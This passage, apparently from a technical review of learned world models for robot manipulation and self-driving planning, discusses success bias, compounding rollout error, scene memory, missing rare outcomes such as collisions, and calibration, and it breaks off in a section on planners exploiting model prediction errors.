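| DreamDojo-GR1, 2 | Motor commands | 92% | 76.9% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14 | Motor commands | 92% | 87.2% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2 | Motor commands | 68% | 82.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14 | Motor commands | 54% | 84.6% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14 | Text | 76% | 69.2% |
| Wan 2.1, 14 | Text | 58% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.2, 5 | Text | 92% | 43.6% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 43.6% |
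| WanX | Text | 70% | 53.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 64.1% |

Eleven of the twelve configurations showed success after more than 40 per cent of the failing actions. Further training on successful recordings made the smaller DreamDojo much better at ordinary tasks but raised its bias from 51 to 77 per cent. The larger DreamDojo's bias was 87 per cent both before and after the same training. Size did not reduce the bias in either family. Models that take text usually did better, but their test was easier, since a sentence about letting go too early makes the failure easy to predict.

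These percentages are imprecise. All but one are multiples of 1/39, so each probably comes from about 40 test cases, and one case shifts the result by 2.6 points. The jump from 51 to 87 per cent between the two sizes of DreamDojo is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the Cosmos models could easily be. A smaller pilot study in the same paper can't be used to check these results, because it reports Happy Horse's bias as 62.1 per cent in the text and 35.7 per cent in a table.

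In four configurations in the table, the bias is higher than the share of ordinary tasks completed. The larger DreamDojo completed 18 per cent of its ordinary tasks but was scored as showing success after 87 per cent of the failing actions. This may be partly because the judge looks for a difference between the rollouts for the failing and normal actions, so a model that shows the same half-finished grasp in both could count as biased. In those cases the score would measure insensitivity to the action more than a tendency to predict success, though the two are about equally harmful for a planner.

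A low bias does not by itself make a model good, because a model whose videos are all too blurry to show success has a bias of zero. A model is more useful to a planner the more often it shows success after good actions than after bad ones.

Suppose half of the candidate grasps would work. One model predicts success for 90 per cent of the good grasps and 40 per cent of the bad ones, so a grasp that it predicts will succeed works with a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69 per cent. Another model predicts success for 10 per cent of both. Its bias towards predicting success for bad grasps is only a quarter as large, but its predicted successes work half the time, the same as grasps picked at random.

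For this reason, Yang and colleagues warn against treating Wan 2.1's low bias as a sign of reliability. In the pilot, people judged only 6.9 per cent of its videos for failing actions to be physically plausible. In the main results, however, it completed 58 per cent of the ordinary tasks. A model that generated only blur could not have done this, so the low bias may be partly real.

### Training on failures

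If the bias comes from recordings that contain only successes, adding failures should reduce it. Collecting failures on real robots is slow and can break things, so Zhao and colleagues produced them in simulation. They shifted or rotated successful grasps, or changed when the gripper closed, then recorded whether the object slipped, tipped over or moved away. This produced about 62,000 recordings with the exact position of every object. Nearly half of the training segments came from failed attempts.

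The training also uses two additional losses. One gives separate weight to the area around the object and the contact, because that area would otherwise count only in proportion to the small part of the image it occupies. The other trains the network's internal features to follow the same points on an object's surface from frame to frame.

With this training, Cosmos3 Nano's error in the object's position fell by 28.2 per cent, and by 35 per cent on objects absent from the new recordings. Most of the gain came from the recordings, since the error still fell by 24.9 per cent without the extra losses. The model's predictions also became somewhat closer to real videos, including 300 recordings of real failed grasps, although it had trained only on simulated ones.

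DreamDojo is the exception. With more failures in its training data, its gripper predictions improved, but its error in the object's position rose from 9.6 to 11.6 pixels.

Part of Cosmos3 Nano's gain may have come from greater familiarity with the simulator rather than from training on failures. Its object error fell by 21 per cent on clips related to failures and by 37 per cent on the others. Comparing training mixtures better isolates the effect of the failure data. After training only on successful holding, the error was 12.8 pixels on attempts where the gripper closed without securing the object. Replacing half of that data with failed attempts of this kind lowered the error by 18 per cent, to 10.5 pixels.

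Zhao and colleagues also tested whether Cosmos3 Nano's predictions changed correctly with the action. They used 100 pairs of recordings that start from the same frame and continue with different actions. For each pair, they compared the difference between the two predicted videos with the difference between the two recorded ones. The training lowered the error in the predicted difference by 43.3 per cent, from 7.35 to 4.17. A model that predicted the same video for both actions would have scored 6.06, so Cosmos3 Nano did worse than that before the training and 31 per cent better after it.

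These measures cover the motion of objects over 16 frames, not how often a model still shows a success that would not happen. No planner has yet used the retrained models to choose a robot's actions. Replacing half of the training examples of successful holding with failed attempts also raised the error for securely held objects from 7.1 to 7.3 pixels. The error rose to 7.6 when the failures included both attempts with the gripper closed and attempts with it open. A model still needs plenty of successful grasps to learn that an object stays in the gripper once grasped.

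## Drift and forgetting in long rollouts

Zhao and colleagues tested failed grasps over 16 frames, but a robot can take several minutes to clear a table. A model that predicts one push well can still go wrong over a series of pushes. Its rollout can drift from the real scene as small errors build up, or the model can forget objects that have gone out of view.

### How errors compound

Developers usually train a dynamics model on recordings, giving it real past frames from which it learns to predict the next one. This method is known as teacher forcing. In a rollout, the model receives its own predicted frames, which may be slightly blurred or show an object slightly out of place. Because it never trained on such frames, its next prediction may be worse, and the following step then starts from that worse frame. In *Self Forcing*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of quality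 in long generated videos to this mismatch between training and rollout, known as exposure bias.

A standard result limits how far the error can grow. Let d_k be the distance between the predicted and the real state after k steps, and let e be the largest error the model makes in a single step. The sensitivity L is the most by which one step can multiply a difference between two starting states. If two mugs start 1 millimetre apart and the same push leaves them 1.1 millimetres apart, L is at least 1.1. Each step can multiply the existing error by L and add a new error of up to e:

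d_{k+1} ≤ L · d_k + e

The rollout starts from a real frame, so d₀ = 0. The error is then at most e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. After H steps,

d_H ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^{H−1}) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or eH when L = 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a version for models that predict probabilities. The table gives the bound for an error of 1 millimetre per step.

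| L | Example | After 8 steps | After 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A groove guides the mug towards its centre | 6 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | The mug slides across a flat table | 8 mm | 32 mm |
| 1.1 | The mug glances off several rounded objects | 11 mm | 201 mm |

At L = 0.9, each step adds a new error but shrinks the old ones, so the total never exceeds e/(1 − L), or 10 millimetres. At L = 1.1, the error from the first step alone can grow to 19 millimetres by the end of the rollout. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that values of L above 1 are normal when a robot handles objects in ways that involve a lot of contact.

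A low error on recorded test frames doesn't guarantee a low bound, because exposure bias can raise the bound without raising that error. In the proof in *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), e is the error at real states, but L is the network's sensitivity, which may be high for flawed frames unlike its training data. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the real world's sensitivity instead, but then e has to cover the errors the model makes when it starts from its own flawed frames.

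The bound is also a poor forecast because it assumes the largest error and the greatest sensitivity at every step, with all the errors pointing the same way. If L = 1 and the 1-millimetre errors point in random directions, the typical error after 32 steps is √32, or about 5.7 millimetres, instead of 32. But engineers usually know a model's average error, not its largest, and the formula guarantees nothing if e is the average. They can measure how the error grows directly, as *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) does, by giving the model a recorded sequence of actions and comparing each predicted state with the recorded one.

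### Compounding error or missing physics

Errors come closest to the bound when they all have the same cause. A model that underestimates friction, for example, moves the mug slightly too far at every step. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue that "compounding error" is too vague an explanation because it doesn't specify what kind of error compounds. They propose that world models continue existing motion smoothly but leave out the forces that should change it, such as friction and contact.

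To test this, they used DreamerV3, a world model with a policy trained inside it, on a simulated two-legged walker. They varied the friction of the ground from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. The real simulated walker slipped when friction was very low, and its reward fell from about 650 to 200. For each of 13 friction levels, the model received five observations and generated the rest of a rollout of 64 steps, or 1.6 seconds. The researchers then measured how much each state departed from a simple extrapolation of the one before:

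iKCE = (1/T) Σ ‖x̂_{t+1} − kin(x̂_t)‖²

Here x̂_t is the walker's predicted height and vertical speed, T is the number of steps, and kin is the state the walker would reach by continuing at the same speed. In the simulator, this measure fell by about 40 per cent when friction increased tenfold. In the model's rollouts it fell by 2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from no change. The model did respond when the researchers added noise to the walker's joint positions.

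To test whether the model failed only because it was trained at normal friction, Schäfer and colleagues trained another on the whole range. Its rollouts still didn't respond to friction, but in this fairer comparison the difference between the model and the simulator was too small to be statistically certain. Five observations also cover only an eighth of a second, less than one cycle of the walker's gait, and may not contain enough evidence of slipping for any model to infer the friction.

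The name "kinematic" fits the results poorly. A model that only continued existing motion would score zero, but DreamerV3's score over 64 steps was about 30 times the simulator's. Much of the excess came from a jump in the first one or two steps. After that, the predicted motion was smooth and lacked the sharp changes that footfalls cause in the simulator. Schäfer and colleagues treat the lack of response to friction as the evidence that the model is kinematic, whatever its score, but this supports the narrower claim that the model's rollouts leave out the effect of friction. They tested one kind of body and one family of models, which received joint measurements instead of video.

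A model can leave out friction and also accumulate the resulting error over a long rollout, so missing physics and compounding error can occur together. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because cleaner predicted frames would not help a model that has no way to tell a slippery floor from a dry one.

### Strong players with weak models of Pong

An agent can perform well even though its world model produces poor rollouts. Lu, Xia and colleagues reproduced five agents that had learned Pong partly inside their own world models (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). They then froze the models and had a separate policy, trained in the real game, play inside them for up to 512 steps. Balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, a paddle disappeared, and some paddles failed to return the ball or follow commands.

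Lu and colleagues then trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game. Pong scores range from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point.

| World model | Score of the original agent | Score of the policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
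| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The gap may exist because the original agents kept playing the real game during training. New recordings corrected each model in the situations its agent was currently reaching, so the model didn't have to be accurate in every situation. Such correction explains only part of the gap, because when Lu and colleagues froze the models partway through training, the DreamerV3 and DIAMOND agents got worse but the Simulus agent didn't.

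The original policies also produced consistent-looking rollouts in the same models, so an engineer who watched only those would have missed the faults. Each result comes from one training run per agent and 20 real games. Many of the errors are visible within seven frames, so the study is stronger evidence that rollouts are unreliable in general than that they drift slowly.

Giving the ball extra weight in the training loss improved the scores of new policies in four of the five models. In a separate experiment with DIAMOND, the average score rose from −9.6 to −1.0. The researchers used the same game scores to choose the weight for each model, which may exaggerate the gains. The fifth model, STORM, stayed at −21, probably because its main fault was a weak response to actions.

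### A room that changes when the camera returns

In their survey of video generation, Wang and colleagues call models stateless if they predict only from a window of recent frames. If the window holds two seconds of video and the camera turns away from a mug on a table for three seconds, no frame in the window shows the mug when the camera turns back. The model then generates whatever usually stands on such a table. A longer window delays the loss, but the model has to process more frames to generate each new one.

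*WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured drift and forgetting separately in ten models that generate a scene as a camera moves through it. An automated agent steered the camera in 164 test cases, for up to three minutes each. To measure drift, a vision-language model rated single frames from 0 to 10 for the scene's geometry, the state of its objects and the richness of its content. To measure memory, the researchers reconstructed the camera's path from the video and found moments at least eight seconds apart when the camera had nearly the same view. The vision-language model then rated how well the frames from those moments agreed.

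A model that drifts slowly doesn't necessarily remember well. Across the ten models, the correlation between drift rate and memory score was 0.04. LingBot-World v2 drifted most slowly, losing 0.9 points a minute. AlayaWorld drifted fastest, losing 5.6, but had the best memory score, 6.5 out of 10. The first version of LingBot-World lost only 1.6 points a minute but had the worst memory score, 3.8.

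When the camera looked away and came back the same way, models often kept the scene's rough layout but lost the textures, whereas they often generated a completely different scene when it came back from a new direction. These scores may somewhat overstate the models' performance, because the researchers screened out rollouts with severe faults. At most 27 per cent of any model's rollouts lasted longer than a minute.

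Developers have tried several kinds of memory. *WALL-SS* (2026) lists designs that keep an early frame as a reference, compress older frames, carry forward a compact state, or store a three-dimensional map with selected frames. The first three preserve recent motion in more detail than how the scene looked earlier. In WorldProbe, Matrix-Game 3.0, which has a long-horizon memory, scored 6.3 for memory, compared with 4.0 for Matrix-Game 2.0. Its average single-frame rating was lower, at 5.8 compared with 6.1. The two versions may also differ in other ways.

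A stored map can bring an object back into view, but it doesn't record what happened to the object while it was off camera. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of such changes, using 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one case, a cat starts to jump onto a bed, the camera turns away, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. Only 2,073 videos hid the object and showed it again clearly enough to judge. Models that received only text often kept the object in view throughout, so those videos couldn't test this ability.

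Gen3C, which stores the scene's geometry, brought the object back in 73 per cent of its videos. Its score for showing the right state was 0.71 out of 1 when the event had moved the object, and 0.56 when it had changed the object in place, for example by folding it or tipping it over. These scores average a vision-language model's confidence in the correct answers, so they are not success rates. In the one direct comparison between small and large versions of Wan 2.1, the larger model did not do better. It scored 0.62 with 14 billion parameters, and the smaller one scored 0.66 with 1.3 billion.

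A robot that turned away from a cup that is being filled could plan with a model that still shows the cup half full. The stored image would be sharp, and it would have been correct when the robot last looked.

### Training on imperfect frames

The direct remedy for exposure bias is to train the model on its own outputs. In Self Forcing, the model generates a whole video during training, conditioning each frame on those it has already generated. The video soon diverges from any particular recording, so the loss compares the distribution of generated videos with that of real videos instead of matching them frame by frame.

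This makes training slower, because the model has to generate the frames one after another. Huang and colleagues limited the computation by starting from an already trained model that needs few denoising steps, and by computing the training adjustments only for the last of those steps. They also stopped the adjustments from passing back to earlier frames. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains that this keeps the computation for long rollouts manageable but makes the learning local to each chunk of video. For example, if a bad tenth frame ruins the twentieth, the training corrects the twentieth without tracing the error back to the tenth.

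*RoboWorld* (2026) describes another difficulty with robot recordings. Suppose the recorded gripper pushes a mug, but in the model's rollout the mug has drifted 3 centimetres to the side, out of the gripper's path. If the training target is still the recorded next frame, the model learns that a gripper can move a mug without touching it. *AR Forcing* (2026) trains a robot navigation model on its own rollouts, using the ordinary diffusion loss and no extra networks. This is simpler than comparing whole videos, but the same kind of mismatch could affect it.

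Training on short rollouts may also miss faults that appear later. *ABot-World-0* (2026) compares two versions of a model, both trained on their own outputs. In the second half of 60-second rollouts, the version with short-range supervision produced stronger colours, more blur and more repeated patches than the version supervised over longer stretches. *LongForcing* (2026) reports that training with longer-range supervision raised a score for following first-person controls by 23.9 points without slowing the finished model, but it leaves persistent memory to future work.

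Nor does the mismatch explain all drift. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) points to colour shifts and blur in models whose training had already removed it.

Adding noise to the past frames during training is an alternative that takes less compute. Diffusion forcing adds a different random amount of noise to each frame, so the model learns to continue from an imperfect past. Random noise is a poor substitute for the model's real errors, though. Training on grainy frames with a mug in the right place doesn't prepare the model for a sharp frame that shows the mug 2 centimetres too far along. Some developers also add noise to the past frames when running the model, but Huang and colleagues report that this makes the video less consistent over time and slower to generate.

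All these methods can make a long rollout look better without making it more accurate. *WorldPlanner* (2025) uses a small diffusion model for long rollouts and argues that each denoising step pulls the prediction back towards a realistic image. But a realistic image can still show a mug in the wrong place, so a planner still needs a test that compares the rollout with what really happened.

### How far ahead to plan

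A planner can avoid much of the drift by using shorter rollouts. In the example with 1-millimetre errors and L = 1.1, cutting the horizon from 32 steps to 8 lowers the bound from 201 millimetres to 11. But a short rollout may end before a good plan starts to look better than a bad one.

Suppose a mug has to reach a mark 20 centimetres away, each push can move it up to 10 centimetres, and a box blocks the direct path after 12 centimetres. Going round the box takes four pushes: one to the side, two forward and one back to the original line. A planner with a horizon of two pushes picks the pair that leaves the mug closest to the mark. Two pushes straight ahead leave the mug against the box, 8 centimetres from the mark. The first two pushes of the detour leave it 14 centimetres away, so the planner chooses the direct path.

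Replanning doesn't free the mug, because from its position against the box, one push sideways and one forward would leave it 10 centimetres from the mark, farther away than it is now. A planner with a horizon of four pushes would have found the detour at the start, with a predicted final distance of zero. It would choose the detour over the direct path as long as each predicted distance was off by less than 4 centimetres. A useful horizon is therefore long enough to show the better plan's advantage, but short enough that prediction errors don't outweigh it.

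*Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (2026) tested scenes in which a path that looks good for an object later requires movements the robot cannot make. Planning one step ahead succeeded in 50 per cent of these scenes, while planning the whole path succeeded in 73 per cent. Planning the whole path had no such advantage in the study's other two kinds of scene, and the paper suggests that prediction errors may have accumulated during the longer search.

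*HaM-World* (2026) varies the planning horizon while keeping the trained model fixed. On four simulated control tasks, the cross-entropy method did best with horizons between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, three of the four tasks had returns 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the usual setting, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. Drift may not be the only reason for the lower returns. The planner tried the same number of candidate sequences at every horizon, so it searched less thoroughly when each sequence had more movements to choose.

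The horizon also matters when training a policy inside a world model. When Schäfer and colleagues trained the walker's policy on imagined rollouts of 64 steps instead of 15, its final reward was about 400 instead of 955. They don't claim that poor long rollouts caused the drop, because several other factors can make such training unstable.

Frequent replanning also limits drift, but it requires a fast model. *WorldPlanner* cites a test of model predictive control with NVIDIA's large Cosmos model in which each update took up to several minutes, even though the planner looked only one step ahead.

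Some methods let a planner consider distant outcomes without chaining many predictions. *Beyond Myopic World Models* trains a model to predict the state after a whole sequence of actions in one step. This avoids feeding errors back into the model, but the single prediction is harder to make, and it helps only if its error is smaller than what the chained steps would have accumulated. A planner that receives only the final state also can't check whether a robot arm hit something on the way.

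Another approach is to reward progress along the way. In *ProWorld*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to represent how far each state has advanced towards a goal, and their planner scores this progress as well as the distance to the goal. The progress score could rise with the first sideways push round the box, even though that push takes the mug farther from the mark. On four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 9.7 percentage points higher than with LeWM, a similar model without this training. The two systems differ in both training and scoring, so we can't attribute the gain to the progress score alone.

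## When several futures are possible and the model shows too few

Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb as a self-driving car approaches. In nine out of ten such scenes she waits, and in one she steps into the road. A sharp, physically sound video of her waiting shows a possible future, so inspecting it would reveal no fault. To judge the model, an engineer has to generate many videos from the same frame and count how many show her stepping out.

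*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that a driving model shouldn't be penalized for failing to predict the recorded future when several safe ones were possible. It should assign probability to the feasible futures and represent the risks that would change the planner's choice. Models fail to do this when they average futures together, leave some out, invent others, or get their probabilities wrong.

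### Averaged futures

Some models make only one prediction per scene. If training minimizes the mean squared error E‖x − c‖², where x is the real future and c the prediction, the best c is the mean of the possible futures. If a pedestrian has a 10 per cent chance of being 2 metres into the road in two seconds, and will otherwise still be at the kerb, the mean puts her 0.2 metres into the road. She won't be there in either case, and a planner that checks this position treats the lane as almost clear. If the model predicts pixels instead of positions, the mean is an image with a solid figure at the kerb and a faint one in the road.

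*Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem with a square and a ball moving in a box. Whenever an object hit a wall, it either bounced normally or went straight back the way it came, with equal probability, so the researchers could list every possible future. They measured how far each prediction was from the nearest possible future, and how far each possible future was from the nearest prediction. A model that made only one prediction had errors of 15.7 and 18.8. The first error shows that its predictions were far from anything that could happen. The researchers' own model, FlowWM, which samples several futures by flow matching, had errors of 4.4 and 4.3.

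Flow matching and diffusion also train with a squared error, but they avoid most of the averaging by generating the video in steps. At the noisiest step, the network's best estimate of the finished video is a blend of the possible futures. Each later step starts from a partly formed video that is already closer to one of them than to the others, and the random starting noise determines which. With too few steps, some of the blend can remain. Starting from random noise doesn't guarantee good samples either. An earlier diffusion-based model in the same test had errors of 14.5 and 14.3.

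On Waymo driving recordings, the models received four frames and predicted the next 1.2 seconds. A detector then looked for large vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the predicted frames. It scored 15.2 on the single-prediction model's output, 20.9 on FlowWM's with three samples, and 65.1 on the real future frames. FlowWM's score counts only the best of its samples, and picking that one requires knowing what really happened. The score also doesn't measure whether the samples showed each possible future in the right proportion.

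Occupancy models, such as OccWorld (described in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, 2026), can represent an average more usefully. A model that gives each cell a probability can correctly assign 10 per cent to the cells in front of the pedestrian. But a planner that counts a cell as occupied only above 50 per cent will treat those cells as empty.

Separate cell probabilities also don't show which cells will be occupied at the same time. Suppose a cyclist will pass a parked van on either the left or the right, with equal probability. The map shows 50 per cent on both sides, as it would if two cyclists might each appear independently, one on each side. A planner can't infer from the map that one side will be free. A motion forecaster that predicts whole paths, each with its own probability, keeps this information, but it can leave out a rare path if it predicts only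 a few.

### Missing and invented outcomes

If one recording in a thousand shows a pedestrian stepping out, such recordings contribute about a thousandth of the training loss, so a network can do well in training without learning to predict them. Some training methods make this worse. Mei and colleagues note in their survey that generative adversarial networks, an older kind of video model, tend to generate only a few of the possible outcomes.

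The sampling method can remove outcomes that the network has learned. Many diffusion models use guidance, which compares the network's output with and without a condition, such as the action, and exaggerates the difference. This makes the video match the condition better but usually reduces variety. In an idealized case where the network gives an outcome a probability of 10 per cent with the condition and 50 per cent without it, a guidance strength of 2.5 would lower the outcome's share of the samples to about 0.4 per cent. One of the studies below used this setting for the driving model Vista.

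Models can also predict too much variety. Suppose a traffic light is red, so nearly every car will stop. If the encoder has lost the light's colour, the dynamics model can at best sample cars that stop and cars that drive on, in the proportions it learned from the recordings. Varied predictions don't always lead to equally varied actions. In *De-Diffusing WAMs* (2026), a fixed action model received different sampled videos of the same scene, and its actions varied with the videos, but much less than the videos did. The test used recorded scenes, so it doesn't show how the robot would have performed.

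Predicted probabilities are hard to check in traffic because each scene happens only once. Two benchmarks therefore use scenes with known odds. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) tested six video models on nine scenes, including a die, a roulette wheel and a ball falling through pegs, and generated 32 videos of each scene from the same frame and prompt. For most combinations of model and scene, the results differed significantly from the true odds, usually because a few outcomes made up most of the videos. For example, the die in Veo 3.1's videos always landed on the same face.

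Total variation distance measures the size of such an error. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and true probabilities, so it is 0 for a perfect match and 0.2 if a fair coin lands heads in 70 per cent of videos. Small samples inflate it. One CaliBench scene is a lottery with 20 balls, and even a perfect model would have an average distance of about 0.32 after 32 draws. Sadeghi and colleagues use a significance test to allow for this, but they warn that with 32 videos it reliably detects only large errors.

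*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 50 scenes, with 50 videos of each. In the 25 scenes with known odds, the models' average distance from those odds ranged from 0.205 for Cosmos 3 Super to 0.431 for HappyHorse. In the other 25, which had known possible outcomes but unknown odds, the models showed between 42 and 72 per cent of the outcomes on average. These averages leave out scenes in which fewer than 20 videos had a readable outcome. The models that showed the most outcomes did not have the most accurate odds. Generating up to 100 videos per scene revealed more outcomes but hardly changed the errors in the odds.

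Pu and colleagues also changed the scenes. When they tilted a pencil, the models' odds for which way it would fall changed too little. Adding irrelevant text to a board of pegs changed the odds, though it should have had no effect. These are simple scenes with text prompts, so the scores are not error rates for traffic.

### Collisions that driving models leave out

Driving datasets contain very few crashes, partly because the drivers who record them usually brake in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests what models learn from such data, using 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision involving the recording car. Each model received one frame and the car's actual path, but not how other road users would move. The researchers then checked whether the generated videos showed a collision.

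Even when the prediction started half a second before impact, Vista showed a collision in only 9 per cent of scenes and GEM, another driving model, in only 12 per cent. Uncertainty about the distant future can't explain this. In one example, where a van was crossing the car's path, the van vanished in Vista's prediction and the car stopped in GEM's.

In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, Vista and GEM avoided the crash either because the car left the path it had been given or because the gap between the vehicles stopped closing, sometimes because the whole scene froze. When the car leaves its path, the model has failed to follow the action, so not every missing collision means that the model generates too narrow a range of futures. The study generated only one video per scene, so Vista's 9 per cent could mean that it gives every collision a small probability, which more samples would reveal,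 or that it generates a few collisions reliably and the rest never.

The researchers trained their own model on about equal amounts of routine driving and accident videos, and weighted the loss more heavily in the areas around other road users. The model showed the collision in 86 per cent of scenes. The test scenes came from the same collection as its accident videos, which probably helped. But it generated crashes in only 8 per cent of 50 uneventful clips from that collection, compared with 2 per cent for Vista and GEM, so it wasn't simply generating crashes for all footage of this kind.

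Training on so many crashes could still make a model predict too many. On 100 routine clips from another dataset, no model showed a false collision more than 1 per cent of the time, but the sample is so small that a model with a true rate of 3 per cent would show none in about one such test in twenty. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, a car that makes a new plan every second would predict a false collision about once every 100 seconds.

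The researchers then used the models to choose between two proposed paths in 200 simulated scenes where only one path succeeded. The chosen paths averaged a driving score of 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the new model. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959.

They also recorded six trials in which a human drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. For each recorded moment, the models selected either driving on or braking, and the selection counted as correct if it matched the driver's action. Before the dummy moved, Vista was correct every time and the new model 90 per cent of the time. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model always selected braking, while Vista did so 30 per cent of the time. Neither model controlled the van, and the new one takes about 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame video.

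### One pedestrian, three planners

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 10 per cent chance of stepping out. If the model assigns the correct probability and the planner generates eight independent samples, there is a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) that none of them will show the pedestrian stepping out. If the model assigns only a 1 per cent probability, that chance rises to 92 per cent.

Suppose stopping carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 50, and that the car will hit the pedestrian if she steps out and it drives on. If the probability that she steps out is 10 per cent, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the car should stop. If the probability were 1 per cent, the expected penalty would be only 0.5, and driving on would look better. The two choices have equal expected penalties at 2 per cent.

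One planner generates a single sample and treats it as certain, another averages the cost over all its samples, and a third plans for the worst sample. The table shows how often each would drive on when the real probability is 10 per cent.

| Planner | Model gives 10% | Model gives 1% | Model gives 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Average of 8 | 43% | 92% | 100% |
| Worst of 8 | 43% | 92% | 100% |
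| Average of 200 | under 0.1% | 95% | 100% |
| Worst of 200 | under 0.1% | 13% | 100% |

The single-sample planner usually drives on even with a perfect model. With eight samples, averaging and planning for the worst case give the same result, because one bad sample in eight implies a risk of 12.5 per cent, well above the break-even point. With 200 samples, the results differ when the model's probability is too low. The averaging planner estimates the model's 1 per cent fairly accurately and drives on, while the worst-case planner stops if even one sample shows the pedestrian in the road. The worst-case planner's regret is about 0.5 units, compared with 3.8 for the averaging planner.

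The averaging planner has the advantage over the worst-case planner when the model predicts futures that cannot happen. If a railing prevents the pedestrian from stepping out but the model still gives that event a probability of 1 per cent, the worst-case planner stops needlessly 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for the averaging planner.

If the penalty for a collision were 1,000 units, the break-even probability would be 0.1 per cent, and the averaging planner would also stop after one bad sample in 200. A high penalty can therefore compensate for an underestimated collision probability, unless the estimate is zero.

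Averaging the costs of the possible futures is also different from computing the cost of their average. A planner that received only the mean position, 0.2 metres from the kerb, might detect no collision and assign a cost of zero to driving on.

### Randomness, ignorance and estimated confidence

A 10 per cent risk can reflect randomness in the world or ignorance in the model. If pedestrians who look the same to the camera really do step out one time in ten, more recordings won't change the figure, although seeing where a pedestrian is looking might. More data does reduce the model's ignorance. If two separately trained models both give a 10 per cent chance that a pedestrian will step out, that suggests the randomness is real. If one gives 1 per cent and the other 19, the average is the same, but at least one of them is wrong. Two models can also give the same wrong estimate, because if neither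 was trained on pedestrians stepping out, both could put the chance at zero.

Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, try to separate two kinds of uncertainty in text-to-video models. A language model writes ten more detailed versions of a prompt, and the video model generates ten videos of each. The method splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

h(V | ℓ) = h(Z | ℓ) + h(V | Z)

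Here h is entropy, which measures spread. The original prompt is ℓ, a detailed version of it is Z, and the video is V. The first part measures how vague the prompt is. The second measures how much the videos vary once the prompt is detailed, which the method treats as uncertainty that comes from the model rather than the prompt.

This method works poorly in the pedestrian example. A perfect model would show her stepping out in a tenth of the videos, and the method would count that variation as uncertainty in the model. A model that always showed her waiting would be rated as less uncertain. In the tests, higher uncertainty was still associated with less accurate videos. The link was statistically significant at the 99 per cent level on one dataset but only at 89.9 per cent on the other, below the usual 95.

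The video model in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* estimates the probability that each small part of its prediction is accurate to within a chosen threshold. One version trains this estimate by minimising the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the model's confidence and y is 1 if that part was accurate and 0 if not. If a part is accurate 70 per cent of the time, the average score is lowest when q is 0.7, so training pushes q towards the actual rate of accuracy.

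On 83 test recordings of a robot arm, confidence and accuracy differed by 7 percentage points on average, and by 17 in the worst group of predictions. In unfamiliar scenes the gaps were about 10 and 17 points. But the correlation between confidence and the size of the error was only −0.15 on these recordings, and −0.17 or −0.37 on another dataset, depending on the version. A model can be perfectly calibrated without its confidence showing where the errors are, for example if it assigns 90 per cent confidence everywhere and is right 90 per cent of the time. In a direct comparison, disagreement between samples correlated with the error about as strongly as the confidence estimate did (0.42, against −0.36), but measuring it takes several times as much computation.

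The calibration guarantee holds only for scenes like those in the training data. The estimate also doesn't show what else might happen. A model could correctly assign 90 per cent confidence to the patch of road in front of the pedestrian staying empty, but the planner would still have no video of her standing there.

Taking more samples doesn't help if the model never generates a video of the pedestrian stepping into the road. If 300 samples all show the pedestrian waiting, the model probably gives the other outcome less than a 1 per cent chance, because an outcome with a 1 per cent chance would be absent from all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The real probability could still be higher. Even the steering method in *StressDream* can find a missing future only if some starting noise leads the network to generate it. Otherwise, developers have to account for the risk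 themselves, by adding accident recordings to the model's training data or setting a fixed rule that the car slows down near anyone standing at the kerb.

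## When the planner's search finds the model's errors

Sampling the same action more often can't reveal an outcome that the model never generates. Trying more actions carries a different risk. A planner looking for a push that leaves the mug on the mark keeps the pushes with the best predicted results, but some of those pushes would turn out worse than the model predicts. The more pushes the planner tries, the more chances it has to find one of these.

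### The best of 300 equal pushes

Suppose 300 candidate pushes would all leave the mug 12 centimetres from the mark, and the model's errors in predicting this distance are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A test on randomly chosen pushes would show that the model is accurate and unbiased. But the planner picks the push with the shortest predicted distance, which is the one the model underestimates most. With 300 candidates, the largest underestimate averages about 2.9 centimetres, so the model predicts on average that the chosen push will leave the mug 9.1 centimetres from the mark instead of 12. With 9,000 such candidates, the largest underestimate would average 3.8 centimetres.

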